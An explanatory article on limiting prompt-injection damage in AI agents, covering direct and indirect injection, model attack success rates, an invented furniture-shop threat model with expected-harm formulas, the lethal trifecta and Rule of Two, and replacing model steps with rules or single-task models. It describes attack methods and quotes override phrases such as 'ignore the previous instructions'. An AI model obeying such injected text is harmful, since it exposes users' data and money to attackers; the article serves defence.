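# Limiting the harm of prompt injection: removing AI components, restricting untrusted inputs and constraining outputs

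## Prompt injection and the three ways to limit its damage

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model, a system that continues or answers text. The attacker writes text that makes the model depart from its assigned task when it reads it. For example, a translation program might return a joke instead of a translation, or an email assistant might forward a private message to a stranger. The attack usually consists of ordinary sentences, so the attacker needs no programming skill, and no known method reliably prevents it. Developers therefore also try to limit the harm a successful injection can do. They can remove the model from a step, restrict and clean the text that reaches it, or constrain the effects of its output.

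### Instructions and material in one run of text

Prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as a single string. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) shows a short program that pastes the user's text after an instruction to translate from English to French. The user types a demand to ignore the previous instructions and produce a threat against a president. Nothing in the string records which instruction came from the developer and which from the user, so the model may follow either one, depending on the wording, which the attacker partly controls.

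Database software has a similar weakness, called SQL injection, but programmers know how to prevent it. A program that looks up a customer by name sends the database a query in a language called SQL. If the program pastes the typed name into the text of the query, a customer can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will execute it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and sends the typed name separately, and the database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value, even if it looks like a command to delete a table. As Willison points out, a programmer who does this everywhere can be certain that SQL injection will fail. If the programmer forgets somewhere, the fix is obvious and guaranteed to work.

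Language models have no such slot, but commercial interfaces offer something similar by asking the developer to label each piece of a conversation: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for what the person typed, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. Nathan Hamiel (2023), in *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design*, uses a short exchange to show how little these labels separate the text. A user asks what Ford's first production vehicle was, gets an answer, and then asks how many Ford sold. Because the interface keeps no memory between calls, the program has to send the system instruction, the first question, the first answer and the new question together, and the model processes them all at once. Training makes models more likely to favour text labelled "system", but that tendency is weaker than a rule enforced by software. In an update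 of August 2024, Willison noted that system prompts had not proved fully reliable against instructions elsewhere in the text. Some developers put punctuation marks around the user's words and hope that the model will treat everything inside as material to process, not as instructions, which Hamiel compares to begging the application not to do something.

His toy program from May 2023 shows the failure. It gives a model several texts and asks for "True" for each text that contains the word "attack" and "False" for each that doesn't. The right answers for his three texts are False, True, True, but with an injection among them, the program returned False, True, False. The wrong answer is in the correct format, so later software would have no reason to reject it. If the program were screening messages for threats, an attacker could get a threatening message through by adding a sentence to it.

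### Direct injection, indirect injection and agents

In a direct injection, the person using the system types the attack. One early target was a Twitter bot that wrote replies about remote work. Willison reproduces an exchange in which a user told the bot to ignore its task and reveal its initial instructions, and it posted them. Many direct injections do little harm because they disrupt only the attacker's own session. They matter more when the system publishes its output, holds secrets or can do things the user can't.

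An indirect injection sits in material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Willison's *Prompt injection* credits the term to Kai Greshake and colleagues. The victim is usually the legitimate user, who may never see the injected text. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without any action by the user, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Indirect injections arrive in untrusted text, meaning any text that someone other than the system's owner or its legitimate user could have written or altered. Hamiel includes log files and the output of other applications in this category.

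Most of the danger comes from connecting the model to tools. A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions, and it works in a loop:

1. The model produces a tool call, a request that software perform an action. The call consists of a tool name, such as "send email", and arguments, such as a recipient and a message body.
2. Ordinary software reads the call and carries it out.
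3. The software adds the result to the run of text, and the model continues from there.

An injection can enter at the third step, when the result is a web page or an incoming email, and take effect the next time the first step runs. Willison says that tools turn prompt injection from a curiosity into a genuinely dangerous vulnerability. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint likewise say that a browser assistant is a low risk if it can only summarise pages, but a high-impact target if it can send email, run commands or make payments.

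### Refrain, Restrict, Trap

Hamiel starts from the assumption that some injections will succeed, and he offers developers a scheme of three steps for reducing the damage.

"Refrain" means not using a language model, either for the whole application or for some of its functions. He advises developers to ask what the model adds and what harm its failure would cause, then break the application into steps and use the model only for those that need it. Reformatting data, for instance, is better done with ordinary code, which does it the same way every time. Not using a model at all is the only measure in the scheme that he calls a complete guarantee.

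"Restrict" covers several kinds of limit. The first is execution scope, his term for whether a compromised model can affect one person or many. An injection that deletes a whole company's email is far worse than one that deletes a single user's. So he wants the application to run with few permissions, isolated from other applications, and with a human approving any potentially devastating command. He also advises developers to avoid taking in untrusted data where they can, and advises against systems that start further agents and act without human intervention.

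"Trap" means applying rules to the model's inputs and outputs, which can delete pieces of text or cap its length. Hamiel is lukewarm about this step because developers have long struggled to validate inputs and outputs for security, even in predictable software, and heavy-handed rules drive users away.

The scheme is easy to remember, but its second and third headings each combine measures that fail in different ways. Under "Restrict", Hamiel includes both refusing to read unknown web pages, which lowers the chance that an injection arrives, and cutting the model's permissions, which only limits what happens afterwards. A rule that strips suspicious sentences from an email and a rule that blocks an outgoing payment are both "traps", though the first depends on recognising an attack and the second can work even if nobody notices one. Sorting measures by where they act is more useful for someone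 choosing between them.

Removal means having ordinary code or a person do a step, or the whole task, without a language model. Input restriction limits which sources reach the model and cleans or screens what they send. Output constraint limits what the model's output can cause, whatever that output is. Hamiel puts permissions, human approval and isolation between applications under "Restrict", but here they count as output constraints. His "Trap" includes both input restriction and output constraint.

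In the toy program, removing the AI is trivial, since one line of ordinary code can search a text for a word, and that code won't follow instructions in the text. Restricting inputs might mean accepting texts only from known colleagues, but a colleague could still paste in a stranger's paragraph. Constraining outputs might mean discarding any answer except "True" or "False". This would block threats and leaked instructions, but the attacker in Hamiel's example wanted the answer "False", which is permitted. In this case, the residual harm, meaning the harm an attacker can still cause when a defence works as designed, is one wrong answer. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answer controls.

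All three also make the system less useful. One measure of this loss is benign completion, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still finishes with a defence in place. Removal works well for the toy program only because its task never needed a model, but ordinary code cannot do a task like summarising an arbitrary email.

### Injections on the open web

Attackers have begun to plant indirect injections on public web pages, so far mostly without much skill. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Google's researchers first searched the pages for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless writing about prompt injection, including research papers and security articles. The researchers then had Gemini, Google's own model, classify the intent of each suspicious passage and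 judge whether it looked out of place in its document, and they reviewed the remaining passages by hand.

Many of the real injections were harmless too. Some site owners told AI readers to change their tone or add context to their summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, and one tried to lure agents to a second page that streams endless text. A few injections were meant to steal data. Several contained commands to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought were unlikely to succeed.

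Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is better evidence that attacks are increasing than of how common they are, because Google gives the growth in relative terms, the method can miss attacks that avoid the usual phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work.

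Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week, including financially motivated attacks. One page contained a fully specified PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to pay. Help Net Security reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took the reuse of the same templates across several sites as a sign of organised tooling.

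### How well current models resist

Models have meanwhile become much harder to attack with prompt injection. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little without the number of attempts and the kind of attacker, and both differ between developers' tests.

Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 model on a benchmark it built with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a graphical screen, and 1,130 broadly applicable attack patterns. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the results, which also cover rival models, in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Decoder's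 *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's account of Claude Opus 4.6 provide a baseline from two earlier Claude models.

OpenAI now uses an automated attacker, a model it trained through self-play to find weaknesses after its latest models had saturated the common tests (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in late 2026, provides independent figures for Google's models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises the tracker.

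| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attack patterns | 0.2% at 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
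| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same test as Opus 5 | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests, October 2026 | 0.01% direct, 2.87% indirect | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% within 15 attacks | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% within 15 attacks | iAfrica |

(OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that GPT-6 Sol resisted, 99.99% and 97.13%. The table shows the remainder.)

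Newer models do resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on one benchmark, the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), though Anthropic adds that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* of GPT-6 Astra calls that model significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

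Results from different tests are not a sound basis for ranking models, however. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which are typed straight into a chat. Its 20.0% rate in the table is for indirect attacks with up to 15 tries. The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but on a graphical screen an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with Anthropic's added safeguards.

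Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed, but by less than if the attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. For Opus 4.5, with $p$ at 4.7%, that gives 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. This is probably because almost all attacks fail in some scenarios, while in others one succeeds within a few attempts. An agent with a low average attack success rate can therefore still be quite easy to attack on a particular task.

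The best figures may be an especially poor guide for anyone running an open-weight model, whose files are free to download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron did worst on Gray Swan's tracker and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a rate of 64.7%. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but the poor score for Nvidia's own model gives no sign of favouritism.

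### Why developers still plan for successful attacks

The companies with the best results don't claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise says that this isn't a technical problem that one solves and moves on from. Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an attacker who combined and adapted several known techniques, which still represented meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

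Part of the reason is that a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and revise their attacks until one works, have beaten many published defences. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns in iAfrica's report that attackers have moved on to long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions.

The other reason is scale. Willison argued in 2022 that a defence which works 99% of the time is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1% until they find it. Attackers on the web hardly need to look, because an injection on a popular page gets one attempt at every agent that reads it. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, ten thousand readings would produce about twenty successes, if the benchmark rate carried over. Those could be twenty misleading summaries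 if the agents can only summarise, or twenty fraudulent transfers if they have access to payment accounts.

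## Listing the routes an attack can take and ranking the harm

Before choosing a defence, a developer needs to know how an attack could enter the system and what it could do there. Hamiel recommends starting with who would want to attack the application and what they would gain, an exercise that security engineers call threat modelling. For each step that uses a model, the developer then answers five questions:

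1. What text does the model read?
2. Who could have written or altered that text?
3. What data can the model see?
4. What actions can its output cause?
5. How many people does one bad action affect?

The second question is who had access to the text, because a malicious email can look normal. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with 8,400 emails in two versions. Both had the same professional body, but one contained a clause claiming an authority that the user had never granted. The test measured how often two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, rated an email with the false claim as more suspicious than a neutral one. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. Their only input was the email, and nothing in an email shows what the user has actually authorised.

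### An invented example: the furniture shop's mail assistant

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to answer its email. The agent receives 2,000 messages a day and handles 1,600 of them without staff, including 600 refunds. It can read any of the shop's 50,000 customer records, refund up to $5,000 to any account and write to any address. The shop has set no limit on the number of refunds.

A route is one way for untrusted text to reach the model, combined with one harmful action that could follow. The model can read all 50,000 records on every route in this table.

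| Text the model reads | Who could have written it | Harmful action | Who is affected by one bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Anyone with an email account | Refund to the attacker | The shop |
| Incoming message | Anyone with an email account | Customer records sent to the attacker | Up to 50,000 customers |
| Incoming message | Anyone with an email account | Fraudulent email in the shop's name | Each customer who receives it |
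| Attachment or forwarded text from a genuine customer | Anyone who has written to that customer | Any of the three above | As above |
| Delivery notes in a customer record | Any customer, at checkout | Any of the three above | As above |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. An honest customer might forward an email that claims to come from the courier, and a delivery note could sit in the database for months before the assistant opens the record.

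An attacker can also do harm without a tool, by getting a person to act. Willison (2023), in *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, imagines an injection that makes the model encode private data and show the user a false error message, with instructions to paste the encoded text into the attacker's website to recover lost data. If the shop's assistant summarizes the messages it passes to staff, those summaries belong on the list of outputs too.

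### A formula for expected harm

The developer can now estimate the harm from each route over some period, such as a month, and add up the results:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{\text{routes}} n \times p \times q \times s$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacks that reach the model, $p$ is the chance that the model follows one, $q$ is the chance that the resulting action passes the system's checks, and $s$ is the harm caused by an action that passes. Harms without an obvious price can be given a severity score instead of a dollar figure.

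The next table applies the formula to attacks in incoming messages, again with invented figures. The value of $q$ is 1 because the assistant has no checks apart from the $5,000 limit. The $500,000 is based on a cost of $10 per exposed record.

| Harmful action | $n$ per month | $p$ | $q$ | $s$ | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the attacker | 100 | 1% | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
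| Customer records sent to the attacker | 20 | 1% | 1 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Fraudulent email to customers | 10 | 1% | 1 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

The theft of records accounts for most of the total, even though attackers try it only a fifth as often as refund fraud. The value of $p$ is hard to estimate. Without added safeguards, Anthropic's Opus 5 followed 0.2% of single attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark but 3.70% of the attacks in a browser test. Because $p$ is the same in every row, a wrong estimate would change the total but not the ranking. Using one value for every row is a simplification, however, because a model can probably be tricked more easily into issuing a refund, which is part of its job, than into mailing out the customer database.

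The number of attacks, $n$, isn't fixed either. With a 1% chance of $5,000, each fraudulent email earns the attacker $50 on average, which is far more than it costs to send. If other criminals hear about the attack, $n$ will rise.

The three strategies change different parts of the formula:

- Removal deletes a route. If customers request refunds on a web form that ordinary code processes, and the assistant loses its refund tool, the refund row disappears.
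- Input restriction lowers $n$, for instance by rejecting mail from addresses with no order on file. It sometimes lowers $p$ as well, if cleaning strips out whatever made the attack work.
- Output constraint lowers $q$ and caps $s$. The shop could add a monitor, meaning ordinary code outside the model that permits or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. A rule that refunds go only to the card that paid would bring $q$ close to zero for payments to a stranger's account. A $200 limit would cut the first row from $5,000 to $200, provided the assistant couldn't simply issue 25 refunds in a row.

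Combining measures multiplies their effects only if they fail on different attacks. Suppose an input filter and an output check each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if both miss the same attacks, 10% do. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines a probe that inspects incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and Anthropic says an attack has to defeat the two independently. In the browser test, auto mode cut the success rate against the older Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. But an instruction that resembles ordinary business, such as a plausible refund request, might get past both layers for the same reason.

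### The worst permitted harm

A disaster can have a low expected harm if it is unlikely. The worst permitted harm doesn't depend on $p$, because it is the most damage the system's checks would allow if an attacker controlled the model completely. In 2023, Willison advised developers to assume that anyone who can get untrusted text into the system can trigger any action available to the model, which supports planning for this case.

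The mail assistant's worst permitted harm is severe, because nothing prevents it from sending all 50,000 records to one address or issuing $5,000 refunds until somebody notices. At the normal rate of 600 refunds a day, those refunds would cost $3 million a day. Switching to a model with a $p$ of 0.2% would reduce the expected harm in the table from $110,000 to $22,000 a month, but the possible loss of $3 million a day would remain.

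Removing AI components and constraining outputs can reduce the worst permitted harm. Restricting inputs can do so only if it shuts out every untrusted writer, which is impossible for a shop that takes email from the public. Expected harm is therefore more useful for deciding which route to fix first, and worst permitted harm is more useful for deciding whether the system is fit to run.

### Repeated attempts

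If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. The shop's refund row has a $p$ of 1% and 100 attempts a month. Since $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37, the shop has a 63% chance of paying at least one fraudulent refund in a month. The expected number of successes is 100 × 1%, or one a month. This average and the harm formula hold whether or not the attempts are independent, but the 63% chance depends on independence.

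The assumption of independence often fails because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, as was probably the case with Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 operated a graphical interface, and 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If every task were equally vulnerable, the formula predicts that the attacker would break about 66% of them. It broke only one task, or 7%, and the success rate on that task must have been about 7.5%. In a similar coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded and the attacker broke 13 of 40 tasks, about half as many as the formula predicts. NIST, the American standards institute, therefore suggests looking at results for each task as well as in aggregate, and testing repeated attempts.

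Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, provide a better formula for this situation. They studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a forbidden answer out of a model, but the statistics carry over. Each target has its own success probability, which they assume follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After a large number of attempts $N$, the share of targets that the attacker has broken is approximately

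$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of unbroken targets shrinks as a power of $N$, much more slowly than in the simple formula. In one of their simulations, $\alpha$ was 0.4 and $\beta$ was 4, which makes the average single-attempt success rate about 9%. The attacker would break about 74% of the targets within 100 attempts, whereas the simple formula gives more than 99.9%.

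Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. They also found that one attack was weaker than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can misidentify the most dangerous attack.

Independence also fails when the attacker learns from each failure. Let $p_j$ be the chance that attempt $j$ succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success is $1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on extracting training text from models, proves that this can't exceed $1-(1-p^*)^k$, where $p^*$ is the highest success chance that any single attempt could have. A developer can therefore use the simple formula as an upper limit if they know the success rate of the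 best possible attack on their system.

Published attack success rates can be far lower than the rates attackers achieve when they adapt to a defence. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test of 12 published defences. The originally reported rates were near zero for most of them, but rose above 90% for most once researchers tuned their attacks to each defence.

Anthropic notes that real attackers usually have less freedom than its test attacker, because they don't know the details of the system and each extra attempt increases the risk of detection. The shop might well notice 100 strange emails from one sender, but it would be less likely to notice them if they came from different senders among the 60,000 emails it receives in a month.

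### Two quick checks

Filling in the table takes time, but two simpler rules can quickly identify the most dangerous designs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the data. The ways an agent can communicate externally are easy to underestimate, since a tool that loads an image from the web, or shows the user a link to click, can carry stolen data to the attacker. A single tool can also combine all three. Willison's example is a GitHub tool that could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish what it found in a pull request.

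The remedy is to remove one of the three, and Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest to remove. The mail assistant has all three. If the shop allowed it to send only fixed replies containing no customer data, it would pass the check, but an attacker could still get a $5,000 refund. Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It draws on the trifecta and on a 2019 rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Meta's rule is that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

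- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person approving its actions. "Change state" includes issuing a refund, so this rule covers the fraud that the trifecta misses.

Meta's example is an email assistant, and its three solutions would be hard to apply at the furniture shop. Reading only messages from trusted senders would remove A, but the shop's customers are strangers. Taking away all private data would remove B, but then the assistant couldn't look up an order. That leaves restricting C, by sending email only to trusted recipients or having a person approve each action. At one minute each, approving 600 refunds a day would take ten hours of staff time. Meta also cautions that people may confirm a warning without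 reading it.

Willison objected to Meta's diagram labelling the pair A and C "safe", because an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the result then depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. A developer who thought only of personal data might leave the refund system out of B and wrongly approve an agent that can pay strangers.

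The phrase "within a session" leaves another gap. An agent may save notes containing an injection in one session and read them in the next, so the developer should treat saved notes as untrusted text. Neither check accounts for the size of the harm, so an assistant with a $5 refund limit gets the same result as one with a $5,000 limit. The Rule of Two also doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answers, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. An injection in a delivery note could still make the shop's assistant give a customer the wrong deadline for returning a sofa.

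## Removing the language model from a step

Hamiel has developers answer three questions before they put a language model into an application or one of its functions:

- What would failure or manipulation cost?
- What does the model let the application do that it couldn't do before?
- What does the model do better than the other available methods?

For refunds at the furniture shop, the answers favour removing the model. One manipulated refund can cost $5,000. The shop paid refunds before it had an assistant, and the decision depends on an order number, a date and a returns policy, all of which ordinary code can check. The case for removal is weaker when a customer asks whether a sofa will go up a staircase with a tight turn. People can phrase that question in endless ways, no form would have a field for it, and the harm from a bad answer is a returned sofa.

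The harm an attacker could cause by manipulating a language model can be reason enough to remove it from a step. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that no safeguard fully removes the risk of an attacker misusing a model's access. It tells designers to plan for the worst harm the system permits. If the system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after other safeguards, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The article gives no threshold and no list of forbidden uses, so the system's owner has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

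### Splitting the task

Few applications need a model for everything they do. Hamiel has practical reasons as well as security ones for splitting the work into steps. Models are slow, so fewer calls make the application faster, and they treat a request for a certain number of words as a mere suggestion. A developer could proceed like this:

1. Write down each step, with what goes in and what has to come out.
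2. Try the simplest fixed method on real past inputs and count how many it gets right.
3. Where the fixed method does well enough, use it, and take away the tools and data that the model needed for that step.
4. Send whatever the fixed method can't handle to a person.

Adding a refund form doesn't protect the shop if the refund tool stays connected to the assistant, because an attacker can ignore the form and send an email as before. Handing difficult cases back to the model is also a mistake, since an attacker can then reach the model by writing a message that the fixed method can't handle.

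Suppose four in five customers who want a refund will use the form. Staff would have to process the other 120 requests a day, which at three minutes each is six hours of work. In return, the assistant could no longer lose the shop $3 million a day in refunds. Expected harm would fall only from $110,000 to $105,000 a month, because most of it comes from stolen customer records. To reduce that harm, the shop would have to take away the assistant's access to records too, and let customers check their orders on an account page instead.

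### What can replace the model

| Replacement | Suitable step at the shop | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Form or menu | Refund requests, changes of address | Customers who send an email anyway, and details that the form has no field for |
| Parser or rules | Finding the tracking number in a courier's standard notice | Messages with an unexpected layout or wording |
| Database query | Showing customers the status of their orders | Answers to questions that the programmer didn't foresee |
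| Small classifier | Sorting mail into refunds, deliveries and complaints | Correct handling of mixed or unusual requests |
| Program that a model wrote in advance | Collecting prices from a supplier's website | Accuracy when the supplier changes its pages, until someone updates the program |

A form works best when its fields accept few values, for example only digits for the order number and only options from a drop-down list for the reason. Many forms also have a box for further comments, which is harmless if only staff read it but creates a new route for injections if a model reads it.

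Looking up an order's status needs only a parameterised query that takes the customer's number. That number should come from the customer's login. If customers could type it themselves, anyone could look up a stranger's order without prompt injection.

### How accurate rules are

Rules can beat a model when the text is regular. *Plant Memory* (2026) compared a set of rules with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 399 maintenance orders. The rules identified the failure mode in 88.9% of cases and the model in 55.4%. The model often took the label "Preventive" literally and classified real wear as planned work. When the developers let the model overrule the rules, the system lost 99 failure events and its accuracy in diagnosing faults fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. The orders were synthetic, and the comparison used only one model and one prompt. Real orders would contain unfamiliar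 abbreviations and other languages, so the rules might not outperform the model on them.

A test on doctors' notes had a similar result for simple facts. *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025) compared rules with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The models were almost as good as the rules at finding a patient's sex, but worse at finding the age. The worst average error for a model was more than nine months, over five times the worst for the rules. Current models might well do better.

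Rules do worse when people can describe the same thing in many ways. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) used regular expressions, patterns that match particular sequences of characters, to find conditions in hospital discharge summaries. The patterns rarely flagged a condition wrongly, but they missed many cases. They found acute kidney injury in 3.5% of the notes, far fewer than the language models or the hospital's diagnosis codes. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes the same difficulty with criminal-court opinions, where nobody could list every word or phrase that might introduce a factual finding. A language model covered more of the findings but occasionally hallucinated text.

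A language model isn't always more accurate than conventional software, even on a task that suits it. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed tools that sort the messages in software logs into templates. Two of the model-based tools clearly outperformed the conventional ones, but the others did worse than the conventional tools. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had trouble producing the requested format, and the reviewers concluded that its results didn't justify its cost.

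These comparisons measure accuracy on text that wasn't written to manipulate the model. A shop might accept a less accurate method for a step where manipulation would do a lot of harm, so it needs to know how much accuracy it would lose on its own mail. *Plant Memory* suggests that 50 to 100 hand-labelled orders from a real plant are enough for a credible evaluation. If rules get 90 of 100 examples right, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish 89% from 55% but not from 85%.

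### Models trained for one task

A small classifier reads a text and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The shop could train one on emails that staff have already sorted. The classifier can't write a message or call a tool, and it takes no instructions that an email could override.

An attacker can still make a classifier choose the wrong label. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to produce a wrong answer, and that making a classifier more robust tends to cause more false alarms. In one of their case studies, a furniture retailer's chatbot has a classifier meant to admit only questions about furniture. An attacker can put a furniture question and an unrelated demand in the same message, and the classifier may let both through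 because it gives the whole message a single label. If the classifier is a language model, prompt injection can work on it as well.

The harm depends on what the label triggers. An email in the wrong queue wastes a few minutes of the shop's time, but a label that approves a refund could cost the shop $5,000. The classifier should therefore only sort the mail, and code that checks the order should handle the approval.

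Some tasks, such as summarising reviews, need a model that can write. In 2023 Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, in *Jatmo*, tried to build one that wouldn't follow instructions. Models learn to follow them mainly in a later stage of training called instruction tuning, so Jatmo starts from a base model that hasn't gone through it:

1. The developer collects harmless sample inputs for one task, or has GPT-4 invent them.
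2. An ordinary model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, performs the task on each sample.
3. The developer trains the base model on the pairs of inputs and outputs, without any instruction.

The finished model receives only the text it must process. With 400 or fewer training examples per task, Jatmo's quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's on all seven tasks. The best attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of cases against Jatmo, compared with 87% against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

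That test was easier to withstand than a real attack would be. Piet and colleagues used 13 attacks per task and chose ten of them because they worked against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so an attacker who studied Jatmo might have found better ones. They also counted an attack as successful only if the output was exactly the word "HACKED". This strict rule probably made little difference, since a manual check of 3,900 attacks on news summaries found only four partial successes.

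*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) tests the method more severely. Suri and McCrae trained three small models to summarise reviews of beauty products, then attacked them with a modified version of HouYi, a program that recombines and varies attack texts. The injections told the model to add the word "pwned" or to reveal the date. On average, the injections succeeded in 10% to 25% of attempts against the Jatmo-style models and in every attempt against a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on the same data. Some attacks mixed languages, and others used words such as "python" that made the model write code instead of a summary. Suri and McCrae attribute this weakness to the base models' original training on web pages, which include many tutorials and other instructions.

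The smaller models also wrote worse summaries. Their overlap with the reference summaries was 0.29 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.88. The comparison favours GPT-3.5-Turbo, because GPT-3.5 wrote the references. Suri and McCrae conclude that better summarisers are easier to hijack, but four models are weak evidence for that. They didn't attack the original Jatmo models, so their results don't disprove the 2023 figures, but the results do make it unsafe to assume that a model without instruction tuning is immune.

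Jatmo needs a separate model for every task, so it can't run an open-ended chatbot. Several of its creators later tried a more general approach in *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues), which separates the developer's prompt from the data. The shop could reasonably use a single-task model to summarise product reviews, provided the model had no tools and an occasional false summary was tolerable.

### Programs that a model writes in advance

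A model can also do its work before the attacker's text arrives, by writing rules that a program then applies. *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) uses this approach to extract articles from news websites. For most publishers, GPT-5.4 examines five sample pages and records which parts hold the title and text and which to skip. It then combines its notes into one configuration for that publisher. A fixed program then uses the configuration to process new pages without calling a model.

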